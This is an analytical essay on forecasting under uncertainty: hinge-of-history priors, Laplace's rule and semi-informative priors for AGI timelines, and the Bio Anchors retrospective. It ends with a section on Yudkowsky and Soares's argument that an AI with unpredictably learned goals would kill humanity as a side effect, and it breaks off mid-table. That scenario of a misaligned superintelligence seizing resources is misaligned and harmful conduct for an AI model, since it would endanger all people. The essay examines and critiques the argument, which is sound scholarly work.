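The philosopher William MacAskill developed a similar argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He calls one time more influential than another if someone who cares about the very long-run future would rather give extra resources to a like-minded person living then. The recipient must spend the resources on direct work, such as reducing extinction risk, and not invest them. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the debate notes that $1 growing at 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, so an altruist who expects better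 opportunities later has a good reason to wait.

MacAskill describes two views on which the present could be the most influential time. One is that people will soon build an AI much more capable than humans, and that its goals, or those of whoever controls it, will determine the rest of history. The other is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, because it can destroy itself but is not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. The philosopher Derek Parfit expressed the second idea in 2011, writing that "We live during the hinge of history".

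MacAskill argues against both, starting from an even prior. If civilisation lasts for $n$ centuries, each century has a $1/n$ chance of being the most influential. If it lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, this century's chance is 1 in 10,000. His own rough figures give a lower chance. He supposes a 0.01% chance that civilisation survives for a trillion years, which gives an expected lifespan of a million centuries and a prior of 1 in a million. Spreading the probability over only the first tenth of that history raises the prior to 1 in 100,000.

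A low prior alone proves little, since every order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable. But if somebody deals a pack in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it. MacAskill thinks we should be similarly suspicious of the belief that "we live at the most important time ever", because faulty reasoning could easily produce it. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want more action against extinction risks have a motive to overstate those risks.

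MacAskill then asks how strong the evidence would have to be to raise the probability that we live at the most influential time from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. It would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. Suppose that people at the most influential time would certainly see signs of its importance, and that people in one out of a hundred other centuries would see equally convincing signs. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which raises the probability only to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill considers one in a hundred a cautious estimate, because the rise of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars could all have looked decisive to people at the time.

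### Priors that favour earlier centuries

An even prior gives the last century of civilisation the same weight as the first. MacAskill admits that this is a flaw, since fewer people remain to be influenced as time passes. The philosopher Toby Ord instead favours a prior that gives more weight to earlier times. A late century can be decisive only if the future is still open by then. If humanity has already died out, or somebody has fixed its values for good, little is left to decide.

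Laplace's rule shows how much difference this can make. After 100 centuries without a decisive event, it puts the chance of one in the next century at 1 in 102. Gott's rule gives almost the same answer for something 10,000 years old, as the row for farming shows. The table below applies MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100 to each prior.

| Prior for this century | Probability after the evidence |
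|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 102 | 50% |

So the same evidence leaves one forecaster dismissing the idea and another thinking it as likely as not. The bottom row depends on where the count begins. Starting with *Homo sapiens* instead of farming gives 2,000 uneventful centuries and a prior of 1 in 2,002, which the evidence raises to about 5%. The calculation also assumes that no other decisive event can follow the first. If many could, the next one might not be the most important.

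Andreas Mogensen raises a different objection in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022). When we don't know how many centuries lie ahead, we should average the chance $1/n$ over the possible values of $n$. We should not first average $n$ and then take one over the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain, counting this one. The expected number is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of 1 in 900,000 for the claim that this is the most influential century still to come. The correct average is

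$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.1$$

or about 10%. Nearly all of this comes from the case in which no later century exists to compete.

Mogensen's own example uses a 2022 version of the argument, in which MacAskill supposed that a trillion trillion people are still to come. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least ten trillion times as high.

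MacAskill had by then clarified that he meant a narrower claim, that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. The probability of this claim is about 1 in a million in the example with a million centuries. Mogensen replies that it is the wrong claim to test. Parfit and others call the present decisive because survival is in doubt, but anyone who knew the narrower claim to be true would know that humanity was going to survive, and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

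I think Mogensen is right about which claim matters for deciding what to do. But almost all of his higher prior comes from the 10% chance of near-term extinction, and a sceptic will ask where that figure came from. If it rests on arguments about nuclear weapons or AI, the prior already includes that evidence, and nobody should count it again.

MacAskill also argues from past trends. He would rather that someone living in 1600 had passed resources on to us than tried to shape the distant future directly, because people then knew so much less about science and morality. If influence has grown with knowledge, it will probably keep growing, and the most influential time is still to come. Mogensen points out that this argument implies the present is more influential than every earlier time, which is also a surprising coincidence under an even prior. He adds that earlier people can affect everything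 later people can, and more. They look less influential partly because MacAskill classes some of what they could do as investment and doesn't count it as influence.

### Who has the burden of proof?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that people who expect AI to transform this century face a lighter burden of proof than such priors suggest, because we already know, before considering any argument about AI, that we live in a very unusual period.

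For example, an economy growing at 2% a year would expand by a factor of about $10^{86}$ in 10,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth at the present rate can therefore last for only a small part of a million-year future. Suppose that at most 100 of the 10,000 centuries can have such growth, and there is a 50% chance that the most influential century is among them. Each of those centuries then has, on average, at least a 1 in 200 chance of being the most influential, which is fifty times the 1 in 10,000 chance that the uniform prior gives.

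The even odds in this example are only an assumption, but so is the equal weight that the original prior gives to centuries known to differ. MacAskill accepts that unusual growth and our early place in history should raise the probability substantially, but not to 10%. In his revised chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2022), he again considers two arguments for the claim and finds some merit in them, but not enough to accept it.

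The burden of proof also depends on how the claim is worded. "This is the most influential century of all" needs strong evidence because it can be true of only one century. "AI will greatly change the economy this century" doesn't need evidence that strong, because it could be true of this century and many others. A sceptic can't apply the first claim's low prior to the second.

### Declining to give a probability

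In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen took a more agnostic position: nobody can foresee where a technology as far-reaching as AI will lead, so every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He still thought that society should press ahead with AI.

Each specific scenario is unlikely, as is each combination in a lottery, but this tells us little about how likely extinction is. Many different scenarios could end in extinction, and its probability is the sum of theirs. If a forecaster considers a thousand scenarios equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1%, but the probability of extinction is 0.5% if five of them end that way and 90% if nine hundred do.

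The blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", the step from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine". He repeated the charge in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) against critics of a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which put human-level AI in the 2050s. Many critics argued that such a model could easily be wrong and concluded that they needn't worry. The model did turn out to be wrong, but because AI was improving much *faster* than it assumed. Alexander recommends treating fallible forecasts as small pieces of evidence, which can reduce near-total uncertainty to partial uncertainty.

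Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make an outcome safe, but it doesn't make it dangerous either, and a model's errors could have been in the opposite direction. There can still be a reasonable case for pressing ahead with AI under deep uncertainty, for instance that the expected benefits are large or that delay has its own dangers. But those are claims about AI, and they need evidence just as claims about its risks do.

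The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor limit their agnosticism to public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government which restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so, and that a bare probability is no justification. A forecaster could support a number in one of three ways, and they find that each fails for extinction by AI:

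- Past cases support an insurer's estimate of car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too different to help.
- A reliable theory supports estimates of asteroid impacts, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
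- Personal judgement remains, but the judgements disagree wildly. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting specialist 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more.

They think a good track record would not settle the matter. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with all probabilities equally common, showing reliably that the forecaster without this limit is better takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts. They use the logarithmic score, which penalizes surprise in the same way as Doyle's game.

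Much of this difficulty comes from the set-up. If both forecasters answer the *same* questions, about 100,000 are enough. If all those questions concern events with a probability below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. So it is possible to measure skill at judging rare events. But nobody has 1,100 resolved questions that resemble human extinction, so the lack of similar past cases is the real limit on what a track record can show.

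In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread through society over decades. They base this forecast of continuity on claims about how slowly organisations adopt new tools, not on ignorance, so it is a specific theory that events could provide evidence against.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further and rejects stating any probability of doom. If somebody gives a 30% chance of catastrophe, neither outcome would show that the number was wrong. The essay recommends predictions that researchers can test, for example that a certain kind of training will make models deceptive. It also notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap and reversible measures, and decide in advance how much observed harm would trigger further action.

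This is good advice, but people still have to judge probabilities. A single forecast of rain at 30% can't be shown wrong either, and people still use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella. An official choosing which approaches to fund, or how low to set a threshold, also has to judge which dangers deserve the money. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), of the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy.

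On expected cost alone, a $1 billion safeguard that would prevent a $100 billion loss in a disaster is worth buying if the disaster's probability is above 1%. A government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. It could use a range instead of a single number, but the middle half of the AI experts' answers in the tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%. That range includes the 1% threshold, so the government would need another rule.

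Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Several readers of their essay replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that policies should do well in that case too. One reader imagined reliable but vague news that aliens would arrive in 20 years. Nobody would have past cases or a theory to predict what the aliens would do, but few people would want their governments to wait for either before preparing.

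## Does ignorance make advanced AI later or sooner?

The simplest agnostic forecast of when advanced AI will arrive uses only the fact that researchers have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 1956 and haven't yet succeeded. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. A rule more than two centuries old converts the years of failure into the probability that AGI arrives next year. That probability depends on the starting year, and even more on what the forecaster counts.

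### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, $p$, and spread belief evenly over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1.

We can work out the consequences without calculus. Let a computer draw a random number between 0 and 1 and call it $p$. For each trial it draws another number, and the trial succeeds if that number is below $p$. If the first $n$ trials all fail, then $p$ is the smallest of the $n+1$ numbers drawn so far. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $1/(n+1)$. By the same reasoning, the chance of $n+m$ failures in a row is $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next $m$ trials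 also fail, and therefore

$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ trials} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

AI research became a field at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as one failed trial, $n$ is 70. The chance of AGI is then 1 in 72 in the next year, 10/81 (about 12%) within ten years, and 50% within 71 years, by 2097. If nobody has built AGI by 2036, the 50% date moves later, to 2117, because each year of failure is evidence that $p$ is small.

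The length of a trial no longer makes much difference. Counting in months gives a 12.5% chance for the next ten years, and counting in two-year periods gives 12.2%. Gott's rule also gives 12.5% for something 70 years old.

The start date does matter. Davidson looks for a date before which failures give very little evidence about the chance of later success, and tests 1800, the mid-1950s and 2000, when computing power equal to a human brain's became affordable. The table adds 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet drew researchers towards the methods behind today's AI.

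| Counting starts in | Years of failure | Chance in the next year | Chance within ten years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 226 | 1 in 228 | 4% | 2253 |
| 1956 | 70 | 1 in 72 | 12% | 2097 |
| 2000 | 26 | 1 in 28 | 27% | 2053 |
| 2012 | 14 | 1 in 16 | 40% | 2041 |

Someone who thinks that serious attempts began only recently counts fewer failures, and so should expect success sooner. The forecaster has to judge from the history of AI when serious attempts began, because the rule doesn't supply a start date.

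### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and machines than a year in the 1960s, so it seems odd to count both as one trial. We could count units of effort instead. When the trials are many and small, Laplace's formula becomes

$$P(\text{success by the target date}) \approx 1 - \frac{\text{effort so far}}{\text{total effort by the target date}}$$

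If each year that one researcher works on AI counts as a trial, and the total number of these researcher-years doubles in the next decade, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within the decade. Davidson found that the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 with calendar years as trials, but 71% with researcher-years.

The forecast is even more extreme if every computing operation counts as a trial. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computing power available for training the leading AI systems has recently grown about 3.6-fold a year. Ten years of such growth would multiply it by about 370,000, so almost all the trials would still be ahead of us, and AGI within ten years would be practically certain.

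A forecaster could instead count each doubling of computing power as one trial. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest AI computation of 1956 took a million operations. Training the language model GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations in 2020. If the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since then, today's largest would take about $2 \times 10^{26}$. That makes about 68 doublings since 1956, and the same growth rate would add 18 to 19 more in the next ten years. Laplace's rule then gives a 21% chance of AGI within ten years.

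This is higher than the 12% from counting calendar years only because computing power has lately grown faster than its average since 1956. If it grew at that average rate for the next decade, counting doublings would also give 12%.

So the same fact, that nobody has built AGI yet, gives a ten-year probability of 12%, 21%, 50% or nearly 100%, depending on what is counted. Counting operations makes sense if each one has the same chance of success, as with scratch-off lottery tickets. Counting doublings makes more sense if nobody knows even the rough scale of the computation required. Most forecasters who use computing power count doublings, but that choice is still an assumption about how AI works.

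### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule has a more basic flaw in its starting probability. Before any trials, an even spread over $p$ gives a 50% chance of success on the first one. Someone applying the rule in 1956 with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. With two-year trials, the ten-year figure would have been 83%, and with one-month trials, 99%. Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, objected that anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would reject these numbers. Because the starting probability is too high, the rule's forecast is still too high after 64 years of failure.

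His remedy is to keep the structure of the rule and let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- **The start date**, which Laplace's calculation set at 1956.
- **The definition of a trial**, such as a calendar year or a percentage increase in computing power.
- **The first-trial probability**, which is 1/2 under Laplace's rule.
- **The number of virtual successes**, which controls how quickly failures lower the probability.

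Laplace's rule gives the same answers as a tally in which the forecaster pretends to have already seen one success and one failure. A forecaster who instead pretends to have seen one success and 299 failures starts with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Pretending to have seen 10 successes and 2,990 failures gives the same starting probability, but it then takes ten times as many real failures to lower the estimate by the same amount.

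If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, the probability of success on the next trial after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N = 2$ and $v = 1$. Davidson prefers a $v$ close to 1. When $v = 1$, the chance of success within the next $m$ trials after $n$ failures is $m/(N+n+m-1)$. With $N = 300$ and 64 failures up to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

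Most of the effort now goes into choosing $N$. Davidson compared AGI with several groups of past projects and technologies. One group contained 11 ambitious technologies or discoveries that scientific fields had pursued, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another contained technologies that transformed work and society, which are rare. He thought all these comparisons were fairly weak, and settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

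The table gives his results for AGI by 2036. In the second and third rows, a trial is a percentage increase in the total so far.

| Trial defined by | First-trial probability: low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The lower rows have higher numbers because Davidson expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly, which puts more trials in the years before 2036. He then averaged over different versions, with 30% of the initial weight on each definition of a trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

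AI's long record of failure should barely change the forecast of someone who always thought AGI would take centuries. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures lowered the yearly chance only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that a probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% would have to come mainly from a belief, held before AI research began, that the task was extremely hard.

Critics also object that AI research isn't a series of coin tosses and has no clear first trial. Davidson agreed that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades the two gave yearly chances of success within a factor of two of each other. Requiring several steps matters less than one might expect because the second model also leaves open how many steps remain.

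The method's omissions are harder to excuse today. The formula's only input about AI's progress is whether AGI has arrived, so six more years without it have lowered the central yearly estimate from 1/364 to 1/370, even though AI systems improved enormously in that time. Davidson warned in 2021 that the method ignored how close researchers were to AGI. He thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were then far from AGI, but the same omission now makes them too low. He presented his numbers as a prior to be updated with other evidence, and there is a great deal of it by 2026.

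### Forecasts from the computing power of the brain

Other forecasters estimated how much computing power AGI needs and when that much would be available. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AGI to arrive as a result, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AGI did not arrive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec had revised his date to 2040 by 1999, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used similar methods in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

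Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, instead estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system that matches the brain. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. Some started from the size of the brain and varied how far ahead an AI would have to plan during training, from seconds to years. The most demanding used an estimate of all the computation that animal brains have ever performed, about $10^{45}$ operations. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them.

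She then estimated how quickly *effective* computing power would grow. This is the growth in actual computing power multiplied by the savings from better algorithms, since halving the operations a task needs is as useful as doubling the number of machines. The resulting distribution was very wide, with a median of about 2050.

### Does humility push the date back?

Yudkowsky attacked these forecasts in a fictional dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). One character, Humbali, keeps asking "What if you're wrong?" and thinks the question favours a later date. He argues that Yudkowsky, who expects AGI well before 2050, puts more probability on each of the coming years than Open Philanthropy does, so his distribution has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that if Yudkowsky admits he could be wrong, he should move towards higher entropy, which means spreading his belief over more years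 and accepting a later median.

Yudkowsky invented Humbali and said that Open Philanthropy had not argued this way. But he wrote the character after meeting someone who was puzzled that he did not move his forecast towards theirs.

He answers that the argument proves too much. Humans took at least 50,000 years to get this far without building AGI, so a forecaster who knew nothing else might expect it to take about 50,000 more. Spread over calendar years, this forecast has far higher entropy than Humbali's. Yet it implies about a 98% or 99% chance that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits that he would call anyone that sure of it overconfident. Humbali then falls back on the claim that a forecast with a median about 30 years away expresses as much uncertainty as anyone could realistically have.

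A reader who replied to the dialogue objected that entropy depends on a base measure, the weighting that counts as "even", and that Humbali gives every calendar year the same weight. Equal weights are reasonable for a shuffled pack of cards because swapping two cards leaves the forecaster's situation unchanged. Years have no such symmetry, because reversing the order of the next thousand years, so that 2027 came last, would completely change the forecasting problem.

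An endless list of years has no maximum-entropy distribution, just as the wait for the bus has none when its expected length is unknown. Ending the list at some year would create one, but the choice of that year would then determine the answer.

To see how much depends on the base measure, take any forecast with a median of 10 years and stretch it so that every waiting time becomes three times as long. The median is now 30 years. Whether this makes the forecast more spread out depends on the scale:

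| Equal weight for equal ranges of | Change in entropy when the wait triples |
|---|---|
| Years | Rises by 1.6 bits |
| The logarithm of the wait | No change |
| Speed of progress (1 divided by the wait) | Falls by 1.6 bits |

Humbali is right that more entropy means a later date on the first scale, but on the third, a humble forecaster following the same rule would move to an earlier date. A log-uniform prior, which corresponds to the middle row, gives no reason to move the date either way.

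The same reader pointed out that Humbali changes his base measure halfway through his argument. He first measures entropy over calendar years. When that leads to a median 50,000 years away, he treats his own 30-year forecast as the natural starting point and counts any disagreement with it as overconfidence, which anyone could do with their own forecast.

Humility can still raise or lower a forecast, depending on whether the forecast starts below or above the alternative. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance within ten years and another gives it 3%. Both think there is a 30% chance that their reasoning is worthless, in which case they would use the 12% from Laplace's rule. The first forecaster's probability falls to 46%, and the second's rises to about 6%.

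Another reply to the dialogue argued that adding entropy for its own sake throws away information, and recommended asking instead what kind of mistake the forecaster might have made. If the mistake was a false observation, the forecaster should undo its effect, which can make the forecast narrower or wider. If the forecaster has probably failed to think of the right explanation, which happens much more often, it helps to consider what the missing explanations might have in common.

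Yudkowsky thought Cotra's estimate in Bio Anchors was probably too late because it left out methods not yet discovered. Researchers look for more efficient ways to build AI and keep the ones that work. The method that eventually produces AGI may be impossible to foresee, but it will probably need less computation than the best method known in 2020. He thought this also made biological comparisons nearly useless. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He expected AGI to differ from a brain just as much in how it uses computation.

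In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character asks how Yudkowsky can know that the estimate is too late if it gives no information about when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky's character concedes that there is "some justice to that." He now makes two separate claims, that the estimate is uninformative and that his own view of AI suggests an earlier date. This is a real concession, because the second claim needs its own evidence.

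A commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* disagreed more fundamentally, arguing that much of AI's progress had come from more computation, both directly and by letting researchers run more experiments. Over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. The commenter concluded that forecasts should consider computing power, labour and time together, but give the most weight to computing power because it had changed the most. This objection doesn't fix Humbali's argument about entropy, but it does support the kind of forecast Humbali was defending.

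### How Bio Anchors turned out

Scott Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, supports the commenter on this point. Alexander finds that more computing power did drive progress after 2020, and that Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in hardware prices fairly well. The main error was in the growth rate of effective computing power. Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold growth a year, but Alexander gives the actual rate as 10.7-fold, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, with data from the research group Epoch AI.

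Most of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. In other words, each year's methods got three times as much out of a given amount of computation as the previous year's, instead of 1.3 times. Correcting this one number would raise the predicted growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year. The rest of the gap came from smaller errors in the same direction, including Cotra's decision to ignore the increasing length of training runs. (Actual computing power alone also grew about 3.6-fold a year, which happens to match Cotra's figure for hardware and algorithms combined.)

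A rough calculation shows how strongly the forecast depends on the growth rate. Alexander describes the gap that AI had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growing by a factor of $10^{12}$ takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year but only 12 years at 10.7-fold, so AI starting in 2020 would cross the gap in 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. This isn't Cotra's full model, but Crox found a similar effect in Davidson's 2023 successor to it, which had a median of 2043 but gave 2030 with Epoch's numbers.

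Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that programs in 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. The computation required had therefore halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research showed that measured progress depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to gain, while progress on the most advanced systems was much faster. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

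This matters for agnostic forecasting because Bio Anchors included wide uncertainty, but about the wrong inputs. Its anchors differed by many orders of magnitude, yet it gave a probability of less than 10% to AGI arriving as early as the median forecast in the discussion at the time of Alexander's review. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one would hardly change the result. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that the model used single values instead of distributions for algorithmic progress and falling hardware prices.

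Suppose AGI required twelve orders of magnitude more effective computing power, and the only uncertainty was whether that power would grow 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year. A forecaster certain of the slower rate would give AGI no chance of arriving by 2032, while one who put 20% on the faster rate would give it a 20% chance. No amount of extra spread among implausible anchors has the same effect, because uncertainty about a growth rate compounds every year.

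Yudkowsky was also only partly right. He was right that the median was too late and that AGI could come early through either existing or new methods. But he had expected some change of method to make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds that no such change had happened by 2026, and that computing power remained a useful measure of progress. He judges that even the move around 2024 to models that do more computation while answering a question was too small to count as such a change.

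### Where forecasts stand

Cotra shortened her own median to 2040 in 2022, and many forecasts have since moved much closer. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, released its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The update reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028.

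A larger revision followed in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

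Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

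They then tried several ways of projecting the trend. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gave a date in the second half of 2027. Extending what researchers say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their earlier model that matched the new estimate gave February 2027, though requiring the runs to match the slower pace in May as well made the date later. The methods share much of the same evidence, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to, and a speed-up near the bottom of METR's range would weaken the case for 2027. Still, these projections use measured changes in AI research, which neither Laplace's rule nor Davidson's formula can take into account.

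Broader surveys still give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

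Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' probability of such agreement by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%, and their probability of it by 2039 falls from 25% to about 20%.

The two groups answered different questions at different times, so their dates of 2027 and 2050 aren't directly comparable. A company could have superhuman AI researchers before AI outperforms professionals in every office job, and before a panel of experts agrees that it does. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, six months before the AI Futures Project's revision. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because AI that outperforms the best human researchers would likely speed up progress on everything else.

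Recent results suggest that the later forecasts will move earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

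## Does ignorance about an AI's goals make disaster the default?

Predicting when AGI will arrive doesn't tell us what goals it would have. In the 2023 interview with Patel, Yudkowsky argued that not knowing its goals is itself a reason to expect disaster. He thinks only a small share of the possible outcomes are good, so he compared giving even odds to a good or bad outcome to a lottery player putting the chance of winning at 50%.

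### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky made the argument in pieces over a long conversation. Put in order, it runs:

1. Nobody can predict what an AI will want at the end of its training.
2. A forecaster should therefore spread belief over all the goals it might have.
3. For nearly all of those goals, the world that best satisfies them contains no humans.
4. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would bring about the world it wants.
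5. Humans will therefore almost certainly die.

A forecaster can predict disaster without knowing which goal the AI will end up with. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips, staples and tiny spirals, and added that the particular goals he named didn't matter. He said he wasn't making any "brilliant startling predictions", only showing that other people's theories were too narrow. On this account the forecast of disaster is an anti-prediction, because the forecaster denies only that the AI's goal will be one of the few that humans survive.

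Yudkowsky first assigned equal probability to every arrangement of the solar system's matter. Patel objected that this isn't a reasonable prior. He was right, because it also implies that the planets will fall apart with or without AI. Yudkowsky then assigned equal probability to the things an AI might try to maximise instead, which is the version worth examining.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support step 1 but don't share his conclusion. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers may think it wants to solve labyrinths, but if it gets hold of red paint, it may start painting the ground, because it learned to value red ground. The trainers can't confirm which goal it has without predicting what it will do in new situations, which is the problem they started with. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that nobody can solve this problem for very intelligent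 systems. If so, the results of AGI are unpredictable, but concluding that they would be fatal also requires steps 2 and 3.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists the usual reasons for step 3 before disputing the case: most goals give an AI an incentive to control everything, because resources help with almost any project, and goals that differ from human ones are likely to conflict with them intensely. Patel suggested that an AI might keep humans around, as people keep animals in zoos. Yudkowsky replied that Patel was inventing motives that led to the outcome he wanted. An AI that likes having humans around might be just as satisfied with people who relive the same day forever.

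Step 3, however, requires more than a variety of possible goals. The AI's goals must be ones that more resources always serve, and they must give human survival no weight at all. An AI whose goal is to make a hundred paperclips can stop after making them. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that gave human survival even slight weight could leave people the planet while giving up very little. Yudkowsky would answer that a slight concern for something resembling people is unlikely to be a concern for us and the lives we want.

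### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares also defended it in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview about AI systems that are "grown" rather than "crafted". Engineers write a training program, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the AI until it performs well, but nobody chooses the goals the AI ends up with.

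The critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarises the book as claiming that future AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once they are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The essay objects that nobody can test this thesis beforehand.

The main support for the thesis is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat instead of a desire for descendants. That taste helped them survive and reproduce while such food was scarce. Humans later invented ice cream, which satisfies the taste better than anything their ancestors ate, and contraception, which they use to avoid having children.

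This version relies less on counting than the one Patel heard. It gives a reason to expect training to miss its target, since many different goals would produce equally good performance in training. But a forecaster still has to say how likely each of those goals is, and here the argument again spreads probability evenly across them.

### Counting survivors instead of goals

The same ignorance can lead to almost any probability of extinction. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a superintelligence will exist and that 8 billion people are alive.

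| Belief is even over | Chance that nobody survives |
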